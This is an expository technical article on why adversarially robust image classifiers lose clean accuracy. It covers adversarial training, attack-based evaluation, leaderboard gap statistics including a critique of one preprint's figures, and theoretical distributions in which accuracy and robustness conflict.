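# Why robustness to perturbations can cost accuracy on clean data in deep networks

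## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and what a trade-off between them means

A deep neural network that classifies images takes a picture's pixel values as input, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Anyone with access to an ordinary network can usually find a change to the picture, too small for a person to notice, that makes the prediction wrong. The altered picture is an adversarial example. Researchers have learned to train networks that withstand many such changes, but these networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than the same networks trained normally. Researchers call this the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. They disagree about its cause, partly because the phrase covers several different claims.

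### The perturbation set and the two errors

An input x has the correct label y, and the network predicts the class f(x). The perturbation set Δ contains every change δ that an attacker may add to x. In most work on images, Δ is a ball containing all δ whose size in some norm is at most a radius ε. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ2 limit, a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others.

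Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software then rescales to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about 0.031, allows the red, green and blue values of every pixel to shift by up to eight steps each. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, uses this radius for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, along with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a shift of a little over two steps in all of them, or of half the full range in one. For ImageNet, whose photographs are larger, the leaderboard uses an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. All these radii rest on the assumption that no change within the ball alters the correct label.

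With (x, y) drawn at random from the data distribution, the two errors are:

clean error = Pr( f(x) ≠ y )

robust error = Pr( f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ in Δ )

Accuracy is one minus error in both cases. Because Δ always contains δ = 0, robust error is never lower than clean error, and the two are equal at ε = 0. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) note this in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* and call the difference between the two errors the boundary error. A model's robust accuracy therefore never exceeds its clean accuracy. This follows from the definitions and is not a trade-off, which appears only when comparing two models. The clean-accuracy gap is the clean accuracy of a robust model minus that of a comparable model trained normally, in percentage points. A negative gap means that the robust model is less accurate on clean data.

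### Adversarial training

Normal training looks for weights θ that make the average of a loss L small, where L is large when the network gives the correct label little confidence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a worst case inside the average:

minimise over θ the average of ( maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Each training step begins with the inner maximisation, which is the attacker's problem. The program holds the weights fixed and searches the ball around each image in a batch for the perturbation that raises the loss most. It then turns to the outer minimisation, the trainer's problem, by replacing the originals with the perturbed images, keeping the original labels, and adjusting the weights slightly to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Because this changes the network, the program has to search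 again for the next batch, which is why adversarial training takes much longer than normal training.

Adversarial training holds down the clean loss, because the worst loss in each ball is at least as large as the loss at its centre. But it selects weights for low loss at the worst point of each ball, and these need not be the weights with the fewest clean errors. It therefore need not raise clean accuracy, contrary to a popular view that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. On that view, adversarial training should raise clean accuracy because it is the ultimate form of data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images.

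### Measuring robust accuracy

The usual search method in both training and testing is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the image or at a random point near it and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a step leaves the ball, PGD moves the point back to the nearest point inside.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if no perturbation in the ball makes the prediction wrong. An attack can miss such a perturbation, so accuracy measured under any attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact value for norm balls is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no efficient general method is known. Certification methods, which prove that no perturbation in the ball makes the prediction for a given image wrong, give lower bounds, but these are often far below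 the true value.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the network's scores are very large. Multiplying every score by a thousand doesn't change any prediction, but it can make the gradient too small for PGD to follow, so the network looks robust when it isn't. The paper proposes AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence and has no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed.

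Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test, but it became the standard one and remains so in 2026. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that it doesn't show how close its figure is to the worst-case accuracy. They also object to reporting robust accuracy at a single radius ε, because the ranking of two models can change with the radius. Clean accuracy is easier to measure, since it only requires counting correct answers. Comparisons of the two therefore measure the loss in clean accuracy well but may overstate the gain in robust accuracy.

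### Margin, slope and the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the surface on which the prediction switches from one class to another. An input's distance from it depends on the margin, which is the highest score minus the second highest, and on the local Lipschitz constant, which bounds how steeply the scores change nearby. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines a network as L-locally Lipschitz at radius r around x if, for every x′ within distance r of x, each score changes between x and x′ by at most L times the distance between them.

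Suppose an input x is a single number between 0 and 1, and the sign of a single score gives its class, so the margin is the size of the score. If the score is 2(x − 0.5), it equals 0.6 at x = 0.8. The slope is 2, so the boundary is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 away, at x = 0.5. If the score is instead 10(x − 0.74), it is still 0.6 at x = 0.8, but the slope is 10, so the boundary is only 0.06 away. An attacker who can change x by at most ε = 0.1 can therefore change the second classifier's prediction but not the first's. A large margin does not help by itself, because multiplying either score by ten also multiplies its slope by ten and leaves the boundary where it was.

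Where the slope varies from place to place, dividing the margin by an upper bound on the slope gives a guaranteed minimum distance to the decision boundary. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proved this for classifiers with smooth scores. The slope is that of the difference between two class scores, and the guarantee holds only within the ball on which the bound is valid. For linear classifiers, the guaranteed distance is exact. If each score has local Lipschitz constant L, one can fall while another rises, so their difference can shrink at a rate of up to 2L, and the safe radius is the margin divided by 2L.

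Hein and Andriushchenko also explain why the constant should be local. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat around the data and changes sharply in the space between classes, so a single constant for the whole input space would reflect only the sharp changes. Whether a classifier can be both flat around the data and correct everywhere depends on how far apart the classes are.

### Geometric deep networks

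Besides distances and boundaries, this subject involves geometry in the design of network architectures. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein et al., 2021) sets out the general scheme, which is to start from the symmetries of the domain on which the data live and build layers that preserve them. A convolutional network, long the standard type for images, applies the same small filter at every position, so shifting the picture shifts the layer's output to match. Group-equivariant networks extend this property to other transformations, such as rotations and reflections. A graph network works on nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. It updates each node from its neighbours by a rule that does not depend on their order, so renumbering the nodes only renumbers the outputs. These guarantees cover only particular transformations, which may change many pixel values by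 a large amount. An ε-ball contains small changes in every direction, so a network that handles rotations perfectly can still have a score that changes steeply in some direction that no rotation follows.

### Four claims under one name

**On some data distributions, no classifier has both the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy.** This happens if the best available prediction relies on non-robust features, properties of the input that indicate the label but that a perturbation of size ε can reverse. Ignoring these features makes a classifier more robust but less accurate on clean data. Tsipras and colleagues construct such a distribution and stress that the conflict belongs to the distribution itself, since even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, is not robust. *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*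 (2024) states that robustness lowers accuracy if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth, meaning that its slope is small.

**An accurate and robust classifier exists, but the available data do not identify it.** In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) doubt that the conflict just described applies to photographs. People cannot see the perturbations, so a human viewer is both accurate and robust, and with infinite data the trade-off ought to disappear. They attribute the trade-off to how training chooses among the many functions that fit a finite training set. Requiring a function to fit the perturbed images too rules out some candidates, but the function that training then selects may be worse far from the training images. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that people are less accurate than networks on some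 benchmarks, perhaps because networks exploit brittle features that people disregard. If so, human vision shows that robustness is compatible with human accuracy, but not whether it is compatible with the network's higher accuracy.

**A classifier with both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy exists, but the training method fails to find it or the network is too small to represent it.** *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives tasks in which a simple classifier has high clean accuracy but every robust classifier is more complex, in some examples exponentially so. Mądry and colleagues suggest this is because a boundary that keeps the whole ball around each example on the correct side may have to bend far more than one that only separates the examples themselves. Raghunathan and colleagues find limited size an imperfect explanation, since deep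 networks can fit even randomly labelled training sets. That objection is not decisive, because fitting isolated points is easier than fitting the balls around them. Yang and colleagues blame training methods, which they say either fail to keep the network's local slope low or generalise poorly from training to test images.

**The perturbation set contains inputs whose correct label has changed.** *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest perturbation that would lead a human labeller to put x in a different class. If ε exceeds ε*(x), a classifier that is perfectly robust at x gives the original label to an input that now belongs to another class. The formula for robust error counts this mistake, called over-robustness, as a correct prediction.

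The claims differ in what should happen to the clean-accuracy gap when an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed:

| Claim | More training data | Larger network | Smaller radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier has both accuracies | Gap stays, and may widen as the normal network finds more non-robust features | Gap stays | Gap closes once perturbations can no longer reverse useful features |
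| The data do not identify it | Gap shrinks towards zero | No reliable effect | Gap shrinks, since perturbed images constrain the choice less |
| Method or size does not reach it | Little effect once data are plentiful | Gap shrinks if size is the obstacle; otherwise only a better method helps | Gap shrinks, since the boundary needs to bend less |
| Correct labels change inside the ball | No cure | No cure | Problem ends once ε is below ε*(x) for every input |

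A smaller radius should narrow the gap under every claim, because robust and normal training have the same objective at ε = 0. A gap that closes as the radius shrinks is therefore weak evidence for any one claim. Varying the amount of data or the network size distinguishes the claims better, although a method that generalises poorly and a training set that is too small can be two descriptions of the same shortfall, and a better method may have the same effect as more images.

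Perturbations that change the correct label can also prevent any classifier from having both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. If two natural inputs with different correct labels lie within ε of each other, a classifier would have to give two answers for the same input to avoid robust error on both. A different perturbation set can remove this conflict, whereas if features are fragile even though the label stays the same, someone has to choose which accuracy to give up. If the inputs with changed labels are of a kind that never occurs among natural images, over-robustness need not lower clean accuracy, because the errors fall on inputs that the test set does not contain.

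## How much clean accuracy robust image classifiers lose

The RobustBench leaderboard gives each model's clean and robust accuracy, but calculating the clean-accuracy gap also requires the clean accuracy of a comparable network trained normally. Papers on adversarial training rarely report it, because they compare new robust models with older robust models. If a robust model has a clean accuracy of 84%, readers therefore can't tell whether robustness lowered it by two points or ten. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) computed this gap for 186 leaderboard entries, using several choices of normally trained network.

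The entries date from 2018 to 2024 and fall into four tracks, each pairing a dataset with a perturbation set. Two tracks use CIFAR-10, one with an ℓ∞ ball and one with an ℓ2 ball. The third uses CIFAR-100, which has the same number of small images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, but 100 classes. The fourth uses ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

### The choice of baseline

Most of Bunzel's baselines come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark results. For each dataset, Bunzel took the highest clean accuracy listed there, the median, and the median of the ten highest. The same-year baseline is the highest accuracy that anyone had reached by the year in which the robust model appeared. The architecture-matched baseline is the published accuracy of a normally trained network with the same architecture or, for 94 of the models, with a related architecture that serves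 as a proxy. The mean gaps, in percentage points, are:

| Track | Entries | Against the best | Against the median | Against the best of the same year | Against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −11.9 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −29.4 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −17.8 | −8.5 |

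Every mean is negative, but its size depends heavily on the column. The best normally trained model may be much larger than the robust one and trained on far more images. On ImageNet it is CoCa, which was pretrained on billions of web images and reaches 91.0% accuracy. The gap to CoCa matters to a company that could deploy either model, but it is a poor estimate of what adversarial training does to a given network. Bunzel tried to account for this by recomputing the baselines from entries marked as using no extra data, but the best ImageNet figure stayed at 91.0%, so pretrained models apparently can carry that mark.

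Comparing models from the same year barely changes the gap, because the record for normal training has stood at 99.5% on CIFAR-10 since 2020 and at 91.0% on ImageNet since 2022. Using the median normally trained model as the baseline, instead of the best, matters more, but only on some datasets. On CIFAR-10, most listed models are close to 100%, and the median is only 0.6 points below the best. On ImageNet, the entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%, with a median of 82.6%, so using the median nearly halves the gap. The median describes the models that researchers chose to list, not networks in general, and each CIFAR dataset has only 20 to 22 listed models.

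The architecture-matched baseline comes closest to the definition of the clean-accuracy gap because it compares networks of the same design. Those networks may still differ in their training images and in the details of their training.

### One model against three baselines

The effect is easiest to see on a single model. WideResNets are convolutional networks whose names give their depth and width, so a WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic version. In 2023, Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and colleagues adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 with the help of 20 million synthetic images. RobustBench lists it with a clean accuracy of 92.44% and a robust accuracy of 67.31% at the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Its gap is:

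- against the best model on Papers with Code, 92.44 − 99.50 = −7.06 points;
- against the published accuracy of a normally trained WideResNet-28-10, which Bunzel uses as the match, 92.44 − 96.00 = −3.56 points;
- against the normally trained WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench itself lists, 92.44 − 94.78 = −2.34 points.

The robust model misclassifies 756 of the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set, while the three baselines misclassify 50, 400 and 522. Depending on the baseline, robust training multiplies the number of errors by about fifteen or by less than one and a half. The last two baselines have the same architecture as the robust model, but their accuracies differ by 1.22 points, presumably because their developers trained them differently. That difference is about a third of the 3.56-point gap between the robust model and the more accurate of the two.

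None of the three comparisons corrects for the synthetic images. If the same 20 million images would also have improved a normally trained WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by more than 2.34 or 3.56 points. The robust model classifies about two thirds of images correctly under attack, compared with none for RobustBench's normally trained network.

### The most robust models

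The ten most robust models in each track lose less clean accuracy than the average entry. Bunzel reports that their clean accuracy is, on average, below that of the best normally trained model by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ radius, 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 radius, 21.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 points on ImageNet.

Bunzel names a version of WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse added as the most robust CIFAR-10 model. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, 5.9 points below the best normal model, and its robust accuracy is 75.28%. MeanSparse is a step inserted into a network after adversarial training. It suppresses small variations of the internal features around their mean, on the theory that attacks depend on these variations more than correct predictions do. But the step interferes with the gradients that an attack follows. When evaluators used a version of PGD that replaces the step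 with a smooth approximation while computing gradients, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%. The original network, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 for a study of scaling laws, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, so on the best evidence MeanSparse made it slightly worse on both measures.

The same correction removes MeanSparse from first place in the other three tracks, where Bunzel also ranks it as the most robust. The figures come from RobustBench:

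| Track | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the MeanSparse model, before and after the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 75.28%, then 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 87.28%, then 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 44.78%, then 42.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Swin-L, a transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% | 62.12%, then 58.92% |

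These leaders date from 2023 and 2024. They were still first on the two CIFAR leaderboards for the ℓ∞ norm in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) gives the same two leaders. The absence of newer leaders may partly reflect poor upkeep. At the end of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, showed no change to RobustBench's code since 31 March. RobustBench also depends on researchers submitting their models, so its first-place model does not necessarily have the best published result. For example, its ImageNet table doesn't include the adversarially trained networks that Wang (2024) describes in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, which have up to a billion parameters, five times the previous maximum.

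Bunzel found two entries with higher clean accuracy than their architecture-matched baselines, by 0.40 points on the ℓ2 track and 0.39 on ImageNet. Neither is good evidence that a network can be made robust without losing clean accuracy. The ℓ2 entry is a WideResNet-70-16 that reaches 95.74% with additional training data. Bunzel had no published figure for a normally trained network of this size, so used 95.34% as the baseline, the accuracy of a WideResNet-40-8 with about a seventh as many weights. Two other robust models on that track also exceed 95.34%, though Bunzel doesn't count them. All three robust models fall short of the 96.00% that Bunzel uses for the normally trained WideResNet-28-10, which is much smaller than any of them.

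The ImageNet entry is almost certainly an undefended ResNet-50, which RobustBench includes for comparison as the last of the 30 rows in its table, with 76.52% clean and 0% robust accuracy. Bunzel reports 30 robust models with a mean clean accuracy of 73.12%, but both figures are correct only if this row is counted as a robust model. The largest architecture-matched gap on the track, −20.51 points, fits a robust ResNet-50 with 55.62% accuracy and implies a baseline of 76.13%. The undefended ResNet-50 exceeds that baseline by exactly 0.39 points. Without it, the mean gap on ImageNet would be about −8.8 points instead of −8.5.

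### How reliable the averages are

*VanillaBench* is a single-author preprint, and its CIFAR-100 results have a more serious problem than the ResNet-50. Bunzel puts the MeanSparse model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its matched baseline. That makes the baseline 95.34%, which is the accuracy of the WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The largest gap on the track, 34.48 points for another WideResNet-70-16 with 60.86% accuracy, implies the same baseline. Bunzel seems to have compared robust models for 100 classes with a normal model for ten.

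RobustBench lists six CIFAR-100 models with the WideResNet-70-16 architecture. If their baseline were 80.75%, the figure Bunzel gives for a normal WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, the mean gap for the track would shrink from −17.5 to about −15.2 points, and the gap for the MeanSparse model would shrink from −20.2 to −5.6. The MeanSparse model's loss may be larger than 5.6 points, because a normally trained WideResNet-70-16 could be more accurate than the smaller network.

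About half of all the architecture matches are proxies, and Bunzel reports the direct matches separately. The mean gaps for direct matches are −7.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ radius, −4.0 with the ℓ2 radius, −14.0 on CIFAR-100 and −8.5 on ImageNet. These figures are more reliable, especially for CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-100 mean covers ten models and the ℓ2 mean nine. Bunzel treats every ImageNet match as direct, although several of the robust models have modified first layers or combine two networks.

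Some of the figure captions contradict the tables. One caption puts the clean accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model at 64% or less, but the mean in the tables is 87.5%. Another gives a range of 79% to 95% for CIFAR-100, but the mean in the tables is 66.6%. Bunzel also says that MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with a normal one, has the smallest gap on CIFAR-10, but that gap is based on an accuracy of 95.23%, which belongs to an earlier method of the same kind.

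The averages also mix models that differ widely in clean accuracy and robustness. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries on the ℓ∞ track have a robust accuracy below 2%, because AutoAttack broke their defences. Their clean accuracy averages 91.2%, so removing them would widen the mean gap slightly. A five-layer network is at the other extreme, with 44.73% clean accuracy, almost 55 points below the best normal model. Its developers trained it so that they could prove its robustness, and the proof covers 32.24% of the test images.

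These faults make the decimal places unreliable, but not the finding that robust models usually have lower clean accuracy than normal models of similar design. The loss is several percentage points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and more on CIFAR-100. Bunzel recommends training robust and normal versions of each architecture under one protocol, which would remove the need for proxies and for baselines from other papers.

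### Differences between the tracks

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are fairly comparable because they share the same image size and ℓ∞ radius. Among direct matches only, the mean gap grows from −7.9 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, to −14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100. The WideResNet-28-10 models of Wang, Pang and colleagues show the same pattern, falling 3.56 points below Bunzel's baseline of 96.00% on CIFAR-10 and 8.17 points below the baseline of 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

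Robust training lowers clean accuracy by more percentage points on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, plausibly because more classes bring more decision boundaries, so a picture is more likely to be near one. But CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training pictures per class, against 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and having fewer examples would widen the gap too. The comparison also depends on the measure, since for the two WideResNet-28-10 models, robust training multiplies clean errors by 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and by 1.4 on CIFAR-100. The loss in points is larger on CIFAR-100 partly because normal networks already make more errors there.

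The number of classes can't determine the gap alone, because ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100 but a smaller mean gap, close to that of CIFAR-10. ImageNet's ℓ∞ radius is half as large, and it has more training images per class and more pixels per image. Any of these differences could affect the gap.

The two CIFAR-10 tracks use the same dataset but different perturbation sets. Neither ball contains the other, since the ℓ2 ball allows a larger change to a single colour value and the ℓ∞ ball allows larger changes to all of them at once. In practice, networks withstand ℓ2 perturbations more easily. The WideResNet-70-16 that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained for the ℓ∞ track has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy, while their ℓ2 version has 95.54% and 84.97%. The less demanding perturbation set thus goes with a smaller loss of clean accuracy, as all four explanations for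 the trade-off predict.

### Correlation across published models

On average, the most robust models on the leaderboard also have higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ radius, the ten most robust models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, against 87.49% for the whole track. The top ten also have higher clean accuracy on the other three tracks, by 8.3 points on CIFAR-100. The leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, so these differences don't show that robustness improves clean accuracy.

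Clean and robust accuracy can rise together across ranked models, probably because researchers who want a high rank use larger networks and more data, which improve both. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without images from outside the CIFAR-10 training set. The additional images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%, without either increase causing the other.

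Comparing only models with the same architecture and no additional data removes some of this confusion, but the training methods still differ. Among such WideResNet-34-10 models, one has 91.51% clean accuracy and only 34.22% robust accuracy, while another has 85.31% and 57.09%. There appears to be a trade-off between these two, but a third model, with 88.71% and 57.81%, is better than the second on both measures. Developers also decide how much clean accuracy to give up, and because RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, its entries may give up more of it than users of classifiers would.

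The 2018 model of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the leading model of 2024 has 93.68% and 73.71% on the same data distribution and perturbation set. The data and perturbations therefore can't have forced the earlier model to make as many clean errors as it did. On ImageNet, the mean gap in clean accuracy between robust models and the best normal model of the same year also fell, from 25.0 points in 2019 to 13.7 in 2024. These results don't show how much of the remaining gap better training could remove, because the best published model may not be the best possible one.

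## A data distribution in which high accuracy rules out robustness

Nobody knows the highest clean and robust accuracies that classifiers can reach on photographs. But a mathematical model specifies the data distribution exactly, so both accuracies can be calculated for any classifier. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which every classifier with very high clean accuracy has very low robust accuracy.

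### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers. The first, the strong feature x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d numbers, the weak features, are independent normal variables with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong feature gives the correct label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature is correct only 51.2% of the time because its mean is 0.03 standard deviations from zero.

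Averaging the weak features leaves the mean at ηy but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√d, which is 0.01. The average is centred three standard deviations from zero, on the side of the correct label. Its sign is correct with probability Φ(3), or 99.9%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. In general, the averaging rule has clean accuracy Φ(η√d), which approaches 1 as the number of features grows, even if each feature is almost useless alone.

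With ε = 2η = 0.06, an ℓ∞ attacker can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature, which moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. Averaging cancels independent noise but not shifts in the same direction, so the average moves by the full 0.06. It is then centred three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the averaging rule's accuracy falls to 0.1%. At ε = η, the average would be centred on zero and the rule would do no better than chance. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

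The Bayes-optimal classifier uses all the features. With these numbers, the strong feature shifts the decision threshold for the weak features' average by only about half of that average's standard deviation, so the weak features nearly always determine the output.

| Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of the average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
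| Bayes-optimal combination | 99.95% | about 0.6% |

### A bound on every classifier

Some cleverer rule might seem able to combine the advantages of both kinds of feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none can. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this distribution, then for any ε of at least 2η:

robust accuracy ≤ pδ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves, so the bound is tight at that point.

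The proof relies on the attack making one class look like the other. An input is consistent if its strong feature points to the same class as the distribution of its weak features. Otherwise, it is conflicting. Among clean inputs, 95% are consistent. The attack reverses the weak features but not the strong one, so 95% of attacked inputs are conflicting.

A conflicting input with x₁ = +1 can be clean or attacked. If it is clean, its weak features come from class −1, so the correct label is −1. If it is attacked, its weak features came from class +1 and the attacker reversed them, so the correct label is +1. Both kinds of input have exactly the same distribution, so the fraction of clean inputs a classifier gets wrong equals the fraction of attacked ones it gets right. The same holds for consistent inputs.

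Let A be the classifier's clean error rate on consistent inputs and B its clean error rate on conflicting ones. Then:

clean error = pA + (1 − p)B

accuracy under this attack = (1 − p)A + pB

The coefficient of B is p/(1 − p) times as large in the second line as in the first. The coefficient of A is no larger in the second line, since p is at least one half. The accuracy under attack is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error, which proves the theorem. Conflicting inputs are nineteen times as common under attack as in clean data, so a classifier can gain up to nineteen points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses on them.

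More data doesn't help, because the bound doesn't depend on a training set. It holds even for someone who knows p, η and d exactly and has unlimited computing power. With more examples, a normally trained classifier would estimate the weak features' means better and so approach the Bayes-optimal rule, which has 0.6% robust accuracy. The conflict depends on p being less than 1. If the strong feature were always correct, a classifier could rely on it and achieve perfect standard and robust accuracy.

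Tsipras and colleagues also show which of these rules training selects. They consider a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to keep examples a certain margin away from its boundary, and assume that it minimises the average loss over the whole distribution. If η is at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975, normal training gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training with ε ≥ 2η gives every weak feature a weight of zero, because under attack each of them points to the wrong class on average. The resulting classifier's clean and robust accuracy are both p for any ε below 1. On this distribution, normal training doesn't produce a robust classifier, even though a very simple and reasonably accurate one exists.

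This data distribution may also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Any classifier trained normally on it relies on the same weak features, so the same shift causes errors in classifiers trained on separate samples.

The theorem's assumption that y is still the correct label after the attack is open to question, because the attacked input is distributed just like a natural input of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Someone who saw it without knowing about the attack should guess the other class. A person looking at a perturbed photograph can confirm that its subject hasn't changed, but the theorem's data distribution provides no independent way to check the label. Its classes therefore overlap once inputs can move by ε, and Yang and colleagues object that classes of real images are further apart than that.

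### Two Gaussian classes

Features in real data are not simply strong or weak. A mixture of two Gaussians, one for each class, allows any range of strengths. In the simplest version the classes are equally common, and given the label y each feature xᵢ is an independent normal variable with mean yμᵢ and variance 1. A linear rule multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the sum. Its clean accuracy is

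Φ( w·μ / ‖w‖₂ )

where w·μ is the sum of the products wᵢμᵢ and ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. An ℓ∞ attacker does most damage by shifting every feature by ε in the direction that hurts. This lowers the score in favour of the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, so the robust accuracy is

Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ )

If all means and weights are positive, the numerator is the sum of wᵢ(μᵢ − ε), so the attack has the same effect as subtracting ε from every mean. A feature whose mean is below ε would now contribute a negative amount, so its best weight is zero. For the others, the best weights are proportional to the reduced means, just as the best weights without an attacker are proportional to the original means. A negative mean shrinks towards zero in the same way. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020)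 proves that this operation, called soft thresholding, gives the best robust linear rule for an ℓ∞ attacker.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and twenty-five others have mean 0.2. The clean-optimal rule uses the means as weights, which gives w·μ = 1 + 25 × 0.04 = 2 and ‖w‖₂ = √2. Its clean accuracy is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.414), or 92.1%. The absolute weights add up to 6, so at ε = 0.2 the attacker lowers the numerator by 1.2, from 2 to 0.8, and robust accuracy is Φ(0.8/√2) = Φ(0.566), or 71.4%.

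Soft thresholding at 0.2 reduces the first mean to 0.8 and the other twenty-five to zero, so the robust-optimal rule uses only the first feature. Its clean accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1%, and its robust accuracy is Φ(0.8) = 78.8%. Switching to this rule lowers clean accuracy by 8.0 points and raises robust accuracy by 7.4 points.

At a radius of 0.1 the best rule keeps the weaker features, but with less weight relative to the strong one. The same formulas give:

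| Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 92.1% | 83.9% | 71.4% |
| Best for ε = 0.1 | 91.3% | 84.8% | 75.8% |
| Best for ε = 0.2 | 84.1% | 81.6% | 78.8% |

Designing the rule for a radius of 0.1 lowers clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. Most of the loss occurs as the design radius increases from 0.1 to 0.2 and the twenty-five weaker features lose the rest of their weight. Designing for too strong an attacker can lower both clean and robust accuracy. If the attacker is limited to a radius of 0.1, the rule designed for 0.2 does worse on both than the rule designed for no attacker.

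This calculation compares only linear rules. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows that for two equally common Gaussian classes, no classifier, including a deep network, can do better than the best linear rule. The proof pairs inputs from the two classes that an attacker can perturb until they are identical. Any classifier must get at least one input in each pair wrong, so the more such pairs there are, the higher the unavoidable robust error. Optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best match between two distributions, gives the pairing with the most such pairs.

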